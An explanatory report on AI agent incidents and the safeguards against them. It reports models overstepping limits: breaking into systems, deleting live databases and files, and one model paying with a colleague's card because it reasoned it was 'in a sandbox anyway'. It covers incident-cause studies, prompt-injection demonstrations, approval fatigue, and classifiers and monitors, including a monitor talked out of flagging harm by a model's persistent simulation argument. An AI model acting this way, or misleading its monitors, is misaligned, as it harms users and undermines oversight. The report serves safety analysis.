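Defenders of the July account can point out that the break-ins began with a human mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the incidents to a set-up that accidentally misled the models, and Anthropic agrees that they would not have happened if the exercises had been properly cut off from the internet. This does not settle whether the models behaved acceptably, because a model that has been misled should still stop when it can see that its actions would harm people.

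Anthropic notes that many of Claude's training environments are simulated, so its models may lean towards concluding that they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. In training, that conclusion was usually correct. About 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes involved reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour that the model justified by saying it was in a simulation. In one of them, it paid with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in "a sandbox anyway".

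This helps to explain why the model expected a simulation, but not why it kept strengthening that belief against the evidence, or the invalid justifications in the AISI case. On the whole, the evidence supports biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and, to a lesser degree, in the research model. Opus 4.7 is better described as reckless, because it knew its target was real and did not ask who had authorised the attack. The early Opus 4.6 most plausibly made an honest error, because nobody could hear its requests to stop, but its run is also the least studied.

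Anthropic could not identify a single origin for the bias but found that one decision had probably contributed. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that a legitimate obstacle could not be overcome. It released the other version, which its employees found more usable. In a later experiment, additional training on such tasks lowered the average score for biased reasoning to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, from 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave those tasks out. If training can change the tendency this much without giving the model any new facts about its surroundings, missing information cannot be the whole explanation.

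*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, 2026), an essay by Ken Archer and Nobel Suhendra, rejects both honest error and reckless intent as explanations. Archer and Suhendra describe language models as "plot extenders", which continue a story begun in the earlier text. In their view, a model cannot notice that the story no longer makes sense, so it interprets each surprise from within the story. Their opening examples are a Claude model that blackmailed an employee and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

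Much of the Claude evidence fits this description. Mythos 5 recognised signs that a situation was real when it saw them outside the story, and a reminder of the limits lost its effect after the model had acted for a few turns. Inserting a single sentence into the research model's reasoning made it stop every time.

Other results are harder to reconcile with Archer and Suhendra's theory. The research model eventually concluded without intervention that its story was wrong, and the early Opus 4.6 tried to leave its story eight times. Models with the same basic design also differed greatly in the recreated exercise, from 12% for Sonnet 5 to 82% for Mythos 5. Archer and Suhendra could reply that training only changes which stories a model tends to continue. That would make their theory difficult to test and leave developers with the same practical problem, because a model that continues the wrong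 story can still break into a database.

Anthropic reports that its own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give its account of its reasoning. These disagreements make outside scrutiny valuable, as does Anthropic's interest in how people understand the events. Anthropic has arranged for all four incidents to be investigated by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and did not build these models or run the exercises. METR has access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The initial agreement was for eight weeks, with an option to extend. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR.

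## Incident counts and the claim that the data, not the model, is to blame

Many consultants and software companies say that AI agents in business usually fail because of old, scattered or contradictory data, and seldom because of the model. *Why Intelligent AI Agents Fail and How to Close the Data Foundation* (Mishra, 2026) makes the strongest claim, that the data foundation "is almost always the culprit". The article gives no counts of failures, and Mishra is a data architect at Salesforce, which sells business software.

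The article also defines "data foundation" broadly enough to include the rules on what an agent may access, so an agent with excessive permissions would count as a data failure. It adds that when a second demonstration of an agent fails in ways nobody can explain, the foundation is almost always the problem. The article thus attributes unexplained failures to the data by default, although agents can be inconsistent even with good data.

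### Evidence behind the claim

*Lack of AI-Ready Data Puts AI Projects at Risk* (2025), from the research and advisory firm Gartner, predicted that through 2026 organisations would abandon 60% of AI projects that lacked suitable data. This widely quoted figure covers only projects that already have a data problem. It doesn't show how many projects have that problem, or what share of projects with suitable data organisations also abandon. If that share were 60% too, the quality of the data would make no difference to the abandonment rate.

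Gartner has named other causes. Campus Technology's *Gartner Predicts Wave of Abandoned AI Projects* (2024) quotes its forecast that companies would drop at least 30% of generative AI projects by the end of 2025 because of poor data, inadequate risk controls, rising costs or unclear business value. Gartner's *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* lists lack of business value first and unready data second. In a Gartner survey of IT infrastructure leaders (2026), 38% called poor or limited data a direct cause of AI project failure, and 38% of those who had faced setbacks blamed skill gaps.

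In another survey, of 353 data and AI leaders, Gartner (2026) found that organisations reporting successful AI invested up to four times as much of their revenue in foundations as those with poor results. These foundations include staff and change management as well as data, so the survey doesn't show how much difference data alone makes. Companies may also invest more because their projects are already going well.

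All these figures concern disappointing projects. They can include abandoned projects that never harmed anyone and leave out a project that the company kept even though an agent deleted a database.

Thoughtworks, a consultancy, supports the claim with a detailed case. A user asked an agent how many Medicare Advantage members with heart failure had returned to hospital within 30 days. The membership records came from two databases. Both distinguished Medicare Advantage from Original Medicare, the other form of the US public insurance scheme, but they used different names and levels of detail. The agent merged everything under the shared label "Medicare" and calculated a single rate for both groups. A clinical reviewer noticed the error days later.

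By the three questions used for other accidents, this was a model fault, because the user's request was clear, both databases were correct, and both showed the distinction that the agent dropped. Thoughtworks concludes that "none of this is a model problem", because nobody had written down how the two sets of labels corresponded. A written rule would probably have prevented the error, and a company can write one more easily than it can improve a model it has bought. This is a good reason to repair the data, but it does not show that the data caused the error.

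### What gets into an incident database

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, drew on a broader sample of 200 random incidents from the AI Incident Database. It sorted them into six mechanisms of harm. Three are intentional: misuse of AI systems, attacks on them, and systems designed to do harm. The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and the use of a working system in an unsuitable setting. AI failures were the most common, at 89 incidents. In another 48, Hoffmann could not determine whether someone had misused the system or designed it to do harm.

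The count of 89 cannot settle whether the data or the model is to blame, because Hoffmann's "AI failure" category covers errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output, whatever their origin. It includes systems that misread accurate records as well as those that correctly read inaccurate ones. An incident can also have several mechanisms, and Hoffmann, the sole author, gives no figure for agreement between coders.

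Hoffmann warns that the database depends on journalism and therefore over-represents attention-grabbing incidents. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, measured how much the choice of sources can matter. They collected 487 records of AI agent failures, attacks and demonstrated weaknesses. Among the 336 in which a generative AI system itself acted, 24% involved actual harm. Leaving out the records from one prolific security research website raised this to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raised it to 40%. They warn against treating their counts as failure rates, and they disclose that they work for a company that sells agent-security products.

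The choice of which incidents to count has an even larger effect on which causes appear most common. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers 199 incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 that met its criteria. The most common cause, in 82 of them, was an untrusted instruction, such as a command that an attacker hides in a web page. But most of these 82 were researchers' demonstrations. Among the 72 incidents that caused harm in real use, only two involved this kind of attack, and 62 had no attacker.

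An incident count can also exclude the cases in dispute. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) started with 3,754 records from two databases and kept 695 incidents. It left out harms that came solely from a company's data practices, because its subject was failures between agents and people. So the remaining incidents can't show how often data is to blame.

Companies that sell remedies also publish incident counts. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* reports 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data-security software, including a product for monitoring agents. The cases support the claim that agents can do damage without being attacked, but they can't show what share of damage happens this way, because Cyera selected cases without attackers. ChatSee, which also sells remedies, cites 10,000 incidents. A larger collection reduces random error but doesn't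 correct for bias in which incidents are included.

Incident counts that depend on publicity probably miss many data errors. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) reports that 51% of incidents were silent, meaning the system kept producing wrong output while passing its health checks. Staff took an average of 4.2 days to detect a silent failure, compared with 12 minutes for a crash. A deleted database can make the news the same day, but a slightly wrong hospital statistic may never be recorded as an incident.

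Outsiders also lack the logs they need to find a cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that existing databases do not systematically record this information. For 390 of the 487 records in the Agent Incident Registry, the sources do not report whether safety controls worked. Press reports can also give the wrong cause. Wang, Alam and colleagues mention a headline that blamed an AI agent for deleting a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed the deletion to human error.

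### Studies that code failures by cause

Several teams have read agents' logs or incident reports and assigned causes. To check such judgements, researchers often have two coders work separately and then calculate Cohen's kappa, which corrects their agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two coders agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 50% by guessing, κ is 0.6. Perfect agreement gives 1.

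In the largest of these studies, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions of developers' ordinary work with coding agents and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed attempts at benchmark tasks by agents using seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The table compares the four studies.

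| Study | Cases coded | Agreement on causes | Most common causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Alam and colleagues | 72 incidents with harm in real use | κ of 0.70 when another AI model recoded the cases | Wrong target 32%, unchecked authority 29%, going beyond the task 14% |
| Paul and Nandy | 150 incidents in systems with several AI components | κ of 0.84 after two rounds of reconciling differences | Retrieval 25%, generation 21%, tools 19% |
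| Zhao and colleagues | 1,184 failed benchmark runs | κ of 0.78 to 0.94 across the main labels | Misuse of available information 58%, lack of knowledge or skill 33%, environment 9% |
| Tang and colleagues | 16,118 episodes of developer objections | 65% before any correction for chance | Instruction not followed 36%, cause unclear 27%, vague instruction 15% |

The high kappas may overstate how well coders agree when they work independently. Paul and Nandy measured agreement after their coders had discussed and merged categories. Zhao and colleagues' two annotators reviewed the same draft labels from an AI model, which may have made their answers more alike. Tang and colleagues had two people label 100 episodes independently, and they agreed least on cause. An AI model then labelled the full set and matched the experts' agreed answer on causes 72% of the time.

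Only Paul and Nandy's scheme has a category close to what consultants mean by bad data. Retrieval failures, in which the system finds the wrong documents, are the largest group, with 38 incidents. Together with all 24 failures in passing data between components and the eight caused by changed data formats, they account for 70 of the 150 incidents, or 47%. If we also blame the data for 12 cases in which a model invented answers after receiving irrelevant material, the share reaches 55%, a generous count that is still far from "almost always".

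It also includes cases in which the company's records were correct. In one, a scheduled job changed how the system converted documents into numbers for searching, but not how it converted users' questions. For nine days the system retrieved irrelevant documents and wrote fluent answers from them. The fault was outside the language model, but it was in the AI system's own search software. The incidents Paul and Nandy studied come mostly from a few open-source projects and a small number of companies, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

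Zhao and colleagues provide the strongest coded evidence against the claim. In 58% of failures, the agent had access to the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misinterpreted it. Such errors were the largest group for all 21 combinations of model and software tested. In one case, an agent tried to create a shared folder using sudo, a program that grants administrator rights. It misread an error message that sudo was missing as a sign that it lacked permission, and created the folder in the wrong place.

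Visible error signals also appeared about equally often in failed and successful runs (72% and 74%), but agents responded to at least one signal in time in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones.

But these results probably understate the role of data in business. Benchmark designers check their tasks, so the tasks probably contain fewer contradictory records than a company's databases do. The researchers also left out 1,197 runs that ended abnormally or never finished, mainly because of infrastructure problems.

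Unlike the incident databases, Tang and colleagues also counted the sessions in which nothing serious happened. They found 11 episodes of damage that was hard to reverse, or about one per 1,900 sessions. The count misses damage that developers repaired without mentioning it in the chat. The developers had all made their logs public, so their work may not be typical.

### One deletion under three schemes

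Incident coding schemes differ partly because researchers design them to answer different questions. Claude Code deleted the live systems of DataTalks.Club, an online community, when it ran a Terraform command with an old state file. Terraform creates and removes cloud servers, and its state file lists the resources it manages.

*Agent DoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, classifies a failure partly by where the risk came from, and *The CASE Framework* (2026) gives each incident one main code by what would have prevented it. Wang, Alam and colleagues choose the cause closest to the agent's decision. They published the "wrong target" label in the table, and the other two labels apply the first two schemes' definitions to the same event.

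| Scheme | Question | Likely label | Apparent culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent DoG*, source of risk | Where did the risk come from? | Outdated information in the environment | Data |
| Wang, Alam and colleagues | Which cause was closest to the agent's decision? | Wrong target | Model |
| *The CASE Framework* | What would have prevented it? | Design of the agent's control loop, which lacked an approval step | Permissions |

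These labels are compatible, since an up-to-date file, a more careful agent or a required approval might each have prevented the loss. *Agent DoG* allows two of the labels at once, because it separately records how the agent failed, with "over-privileged action" as one option. Records in the Agent Incident Registry can have several codes each, and they average 2.14.

The percentage of incidents attributed to "data failures" depends on how reviewers assign causes. If they choose the earliest fault, they will blame the data more often, because records exist before the agent reads them. Choosing the cause nearest the decision will shift blame towards the model.

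### Testing causes by experiment

Wang, Alam and colleagues also tested causes directly by rebuilding 96 incidents offline. Most had two versions, one with the hazard identified as the cause in the original report and one without it. In the Replit case, for example, the agent's software tests used the live database in one version and a temporary database in the other. Five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it.

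This is the best evidence for something like the consultants' claim. Differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, while differences between the models explained only 2%. But the incidents differed in many ways besides data, including permissions, instructions and malicious software. The five models were also of roughly the same generation. In a study of five equally experienced drivers, differences between roads might likewise explain most of the variation in crashes, but that wouldn't show that experience doesn't matter.

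The team then returned to the first harmful step in 208 sessions, changed one element at a time and let the same model choose again. At least one change removed the harm in 118 sessions, and in 62 of these, two or more changes each removed it on their own. More than half of these 118 sessions therefore had several causes, and an investigator could have named any one of them.

Telling the models about the hazard often failed to prevent harm, which suggests that missing data was not the whole problem. For the incidents that each model repeated most, the researchers followed every tool result with a note stating the hazard. Harm still occurred in 58% to 82% of sessions, compared with 83% to 98% when the note was irrelevant. The rate fell further when the note also explained the consequence.

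### Whether better models notice bad data

Thoughtworks writes that waiting for a better model will not solve the problem, but the rebuilt incidents, which keep the environment the same while the model changes, suggest that it would solve part of it. The five main models caused no harm in 51 of these incidents, while older or weaker models caused harm in 23 of those 51. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of sessions on 63 rebuilt incidents, compared with 15% to 35% for the five main models. This comparison excludes 30 incidents in which a safety filter blocked the newer model's replies.

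Models from the same period also differed in how often they saw a hazard and acted anyway. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 37 of 98 harmful sessions, compared with 5 of 110 for the other three models. Some of the difference between agents therefore comes from the model, even when they all have the same information.

An agent that avoids harm has not necessarily noticed the hazard. In 64 of 164 harmful sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the hazard had appeared in text the agent had already read, but the agent never named it before acting. These sessions can't show how often the models notice hazards in general, because they exclude cases where the agent noticed a hazard and stopped. Some of the unsafe behaviours that Jha and colleagues studied were more common in OpenAI's more capable models, so greater capability doesn't help with everything.

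In ordinary coding work, Tang and colleagues found that wrong diagnoses of a project made up a falling share of developers' objections between February 2025 and April 2026, while violations of explicit instructions made up a growing share. This is consistent with models getting better at understanding their surroundings but not at following instructions. However, the developers, tools and tasks also changed over that period.

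One rebuilt incident shows that the model can change the outcome even when the data is identical. The folder contained iCloud placeholders, which are empty stand-ins for files stored online. An agent could copy the placeholders, confirm that the copies matched, and then delete the originals. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in all six sessions when running in their companies' own coding products. Claude Sonnet 5.5, tested in the researchers' software, did not delete the files.

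## Tests of safeguards against acting on a wrong belief

Safeguards against upstream faults improve the information a system receives, those against model faults improve what it infers, and those against choice faults limit what it can do with a doubtful belief. In each group, safeguards that depend on the system's own belief tend to fail when they are most needed. In the folder example, the agent skipped its check because it wrongly believed the risk was tiny.

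Suppose 100 of an agent's 10,000 deletions would destroy something valuable. The agent is unsure about 40 of these and confidently wrong about the other 60. If it asks for help only when unsure, even a perfect helper can prevent only 40 losses. A check that runs before every deletion and catches 90% of the harmful ones would prevent 90 losses, whatever the agent believes, but it has to run 10,000 times.

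### Sensors that must agree

The usual protection against a faulty sensor is a second sensor. Suppose a sensor gives a badly wrong reading on one flight in 10,000, and a function operates only when two such sensors agree. If the sensors fail independently, both will be wrong on one flight in 100 million. But some causes, such as ice, can affect both at once. If 5% of bad readings have a shared cause, both sensors will be wrong on about one flight in 200,000. The second sensor then makes the function about 20 times safer, instead of the 10,000 times expected if failures were independent.

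The drawback is that the function will have to switch itself off when the sensors disagree, which will happen on about one flight in 5,000. That is acceptable for MCAS, the 737 MAX function that acted on a single false reading, because pilots can fly without it. Schiaparelli's engineers, by contrast, believed their lander could not land without its radar. A third sensor can solve this problem because the machine can continue with the two that agree.

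Redundant sensors are standard in aviation, but airlines do not run controlled trials comparing aircraft with and without them. The evidence for them comes from calculations like this one and from accidents. Redundant sensors also do not prevent errors caused by a bad rule or a bad inference, as in the Warsaw landing and Uber's fatal crash, where the sensors worked.

### Fresh records and accurate instructions

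A time stamp helps only if the system checks it at the moment of action, as AWS found when its software relied on an earlier check. Even then, it shows only how old the record is, not whether it is still true. Suppose a phone number passes to a new owner every three years on average. A payment agent that relies on a year-old lookup has a 28% chance of paying a stranger, compared with 0.6% if it discards lookups after a week.

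Fresh lookups can help a great deal. In Ren and Zhang's experiment with outdated memory, the agent without memory had to look everything up and almost never acted on the wrong target. However, looking everything up makes the agent repeat work it has already done.

Accurate instructions take little effort to provide. When Anthropic reran the Claude incidents, plain statements about the network or about permission were very effective, while hints were much less effective. But in experiments by the UK AI Security Institute and by Wang, Alam and colleagues, even explicit information often failed to prevent harm.

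An operator can also be wrong about the environment, as Anthropic was, and so give an inaccurate instruction in good faith. AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm even if models don't behave as expected.

### Ensembles and penalised planning

To find out where a learned world model is unreliable, developers often train several networks, called an ensemble, on the same data, each from a different random starting point. The networks' predictions tend to be similar for situations that are common in the data and to differ for rare ones, so the size of the differences is a rough measure of uncertainty.

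A planner can then avoid actions whose results are uncertain. MOPO, a method from 2020 that Wang and colleagues list as a representative defence against prediction errors, subtracts a penalty from each predicted reward:

penalised reward(s, a) = predicted reward(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) is an estimate of the model's error when the system takes action a in state s, and λ sets how much this uncertainty counts. MOPO learns from a fixed set of recordings, so it cannot try out a doubtful action. Each network in its ensemble predicts a range for the next state, and MOPO uses the widest range as u. If the penalty is always at least as large as the error that the model could cause in a plan's estimated value, the penalised value never exceeds the true value, so the planner never relies on an overestimate.

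The table applies the formula to three routes for a warehouse robot, with invented numbers.

| Route | Predicted reward | u | Penalised reward, λ = 0.5 | Penalised reward, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main aisle | 8 | 0.5 | 7.75 | 7.5 |
| Shortcut that is rare in the data | 10 | 3 | 8.5 | 7 |
| Shortcut with a hazard that every network misses | 10 | 0.5 | 9.75 | 9.5 |

Without the penalty, the robot would prefer either shortcut to the main aisle. If only the rare shortcut is available, the robot still takes it when λ is 0.5 but keeps to the main aisle when λ is 1. The penalty can also make the robot pass up rare shortcuts that are safe. The last row shows a hazard that the method misses. All the networks learned from the same recordings, so if none of the recordings shows the hazard, the networks can agree and all be wrong, and no reasonable value of λ will help.

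Planning also magnifies the errors that a penalty misses. Suppose a penalty eliminates 90% of the overvalued plans in the earlier example of model exploitation. A planner with fifty risky plans will still pick an overvalued one 39% of the time, because a single remaining overvalued plan is enough to mislead it.

In their 2026 experiments, Ruan and colleagues tested a related idea, which was to choose actions by how well a model's predictions agreed. This brought only small gains and required the model to generate several futures for every decision.

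### Simulating a command before running it

A text-based world model can predict what a command will do before an agent runs it. This check fails if the world model shares the agent's mistake. Suppose 1% of an agent's commands are harmful and the world model fails to recognise 10% of harmful commands. If the two make unrelated mistakes, 0.1% of the agent's commands will be harmful and pass the check. But both are language models that have learned from similar text, and both may assume, for example, that a variable exists because it usually does. If the world model misses 90% of this agent's harmful commands, the share that is harmful and passes rises to 0.9% of all its commands. Testing the world model on harmful commands from other sources would not reveal this problem.

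The simulator is least accurate when its predictions depend on facts it has no access to. In the deliberately difficult tests by Imgrund and colleagues, Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the exact screen text for 91% of scripts with misleading names or structure, 41% of scripts that depended on details such as software versions, and 5% of scripts that depended on things like the network or the current time.

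Imgrund and colleagues suggest that the agent should look up such values on the real machine and put them into the simulated script. The real run must then use the same values. In the unset-variable example, this would have replaced the simulator's assumption with the blank that the machine would use. But the agent has to know which values to look up, and it cannot fix in advance which of several simultaneous processes will finish first.

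They also recommend stopping any program that runs much longer than predicted. This protects the machine from endless calculations, but it can interrupt legitimate work and leave files half changed. They did not measure how much any of these safeguards would reduce harm.

### Reading the real state

A more direct safeguard is to check the real system before an irreversible step, using a check that can reveal the error. According to Vanlightly, the agent in the Gemini case checked its work after moving the files. It listed the original folder, found it empty and declared success. But the folder would have been empty whether the files had reached their destination or been overwritten, so the result didn't show which had happened.

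Engineers generally regard a check of this kind as good practice, but few experiments isolate its effect. In the closest test, Shayegani and colleagues instructed desktop agents to pause and reflect before each step, which reduced completed undesirable actions by about a third. A confident agent may not check carefully when it pauses, which could be one reason so much of the harm remained. This problem does not arise when software performs the check automatically.

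### Interlocks and separate credentials

An interlock, such as a gate that cuts a robot's power when somebody opens it, doesn't rely on the system's belief. Interlocks have long been standard on dangerous machines, and a controlled trial of them would leave some workers unprotected.

Interlocks can also break, and nobody may notice until they are needed. If an interlock breaks once in 100 years on average and engineers test it every year, it will be out of order about 0.5% of the time, because each break lasts about half a year before a test reveals it. With a test every ten years, this rises to about 5%. Interlocks also stop legitimate work when their conditions are too strict, as at Warsaw, where the lock on the thrust reversers kept the crew from braking.

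*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to an interlock for software agents. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a report and then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks harmless on its own. A separate monitor records every command the agent issues and which files the agent used to make each new file. It blocks the request if the report's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule, or if the record is incomplete, and it ignores the agent's own account of what it did.

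The monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, the share of runs in which one agent carried out an unsafe action fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work. Hossain and colleagues provoked the violations with planted instructions, but an agent that had forgotten the user's restriction would produce the same file history, so the monitor would block its violation too. The monitor can't help if nobody has stated a rule or if an action leaves no trace in its records.

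Similarly, if test and live systems have separate credentials, a wrong guess about which database is which does little harm when the agent's password opens only the test database. The token in the PocketOS case opened both. When Wang, Alam and colleagues removed hazards such as access to a live database from their rebuilt incidents, harm almost disappeared. This is some evidence for the safeguard, but the incidents cover many kinds of hazard, so they do not isolate the effect of separate credentials. The main drawback is extra administration, and the safeguard offers no protection when the task itself requires access to live data.

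### Recoverable deletion

A wrong belief does much less harm if people can undo the actions it leads to. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, examined 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files. Where the reports gave the outcome, the damage could not be fully undone in 40% of cases, took a lot of effort to repair in 29% and was easy to reverse in 31%. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

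Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent can work with the changed files as usual, while the originals stay as they were. After each command, YoloFS lists the files the command created, changed or deleted, and the agent can return to an earlier version.

One test of YoloFS used eleven tasks in which a routine command, such as tidying up code, did hidden damage to the project. Without YoloFS, Claude Code avoided the damage in only one task. With it, Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, Claude Code mistook the damage for a normal result. For example, an installation script had overwritten the project's settings, and Claude Code considered the new ones "safe and expected".

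In those three tasks, the ability to undo did not help because the agent saw nothing to undo. The original files survived because only the user can make the changes final. Zhong and colleagues did not test whether users would have noticed the damage. Their projects had at most 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easier to spot than in a large project.

YoloFS added little overhead. Reading and writing speeds stayed within about 2% of an ordinary file system's, and accepting more than 100,000 changed files took an extra 3.5 seconds. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS interrupted the user an average of 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and nearly all the tasks succeeded with or without it.

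YoloFS cannot recall an email or restore a database on another company's server. Nobody can undo the leak of a password, so YoloFS asks the user before letting the agent read sensitive files. For other systems, Vanlightly recommends logs of every operation, old versions that nobody can overwrite, and read-only backups. He argues that recovery should not depend on the agent, because the false belief that caused the damage can also cause mistakes in the repair.

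### Confirmation by a person

The most common safeguard for AI agents is to ask a person before a risky step. Users approve 97% of the requests they receive from Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it.

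Fatigue seems to be part of the reason. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. But they were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of these requests with an automatic check.

People did much better in the study by Hossain and colleagues, in which 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests. The volunteers were split into four groups that received different amounts of information.

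| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact command as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original rule and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

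Better information roughly halved the unsafe approvals and doubled the time per decision. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The last step, which only reorganised the facts, may have had no effect, because the estimated difference of 7.9 percentage points has a 95% interval that includes zero. Half of the requests were unsafe, which probably kept the volunteers more alert than Anthropic's testers. Those testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones, which is closer to real work.

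Reviewers' attention may also decline over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the code's quality, and they acknowledge that it may have improved. They also found that approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

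One way to reduce fatigue is to ask less often and save questions for steps that matter. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that requests should show whether an action can be undone, with stronger warnings for those that can't. Anthropic's figures give some support to saving questions for steps that matter, because users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its requests to run single commands. Plans may also contain more to disagree with.

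Even an attentive person can share the system's false belief or introduce a new one, as Waymo's remote worker did with the school bus in Austin.

### Automatic review

Anthropic has replaced most of these requests with a classifier, a second AI model that can block the agent's commands. In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and was not subject to fatigue. The testers had refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands it let through, so blocking those six as well would have raised the share blocked to just under 90%.

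These commands were clearly dangerous, though, and an agent with a false belief often issues a command that looks reasonable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a harder test, using 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, though with so small a sample the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In the cases it missed, the classifier had usually identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

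The rate of missed actions partly reflects how many interruptions Anthropic was willing to accept. A fast first stage missed 6.6% of the 52 actions but flagged 8.5% of ordinary commands. Adding a slower second stage that reconsiders the flagged commands reduced false alarms to 0.4% and raised the rate of missed actions to 17%.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result from a stress test with 128 ambiguous scenarios. Claude Code's automatic review missed 81% of the risky actions, many of them because the agent edited files directly. Anthropic lets edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, since users can normally reverse them. The scenarios were ambiguous by design, so the figure does not apply to everyday work, but it shows how much these results depend on the choice of test cases.

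Anthropic keeps the classifier independent by hiding the agent's explanations and the results of its earlier commands. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier that a deletion is safe, and the classifier did better on the test of unwanted actions without this material. But the classifier also has less information about the environment, so if an agent mistakes a live database for a test one, it may be unable to detect the mistake. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that missing context can lead it to allow risky actions. Anthropic has since started giving the classifier a Git repository's current status, taken directly from the machine, before a command that could discard unsaved work there. Anthropic has not published the effect of this change alone.

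A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can be misled by it. Anthropic found this when it tested its safeguards on transcripts of the three Claude incidents from 2026 that it had studied in depth. The classifier from Claude Code would have blocked two of them. Other monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, caught all but the most serious incident, which involved Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had argued persistently that its environment was simulated, and this persistence led the monitor to accept the argument and conclude that nobody was being harmed.
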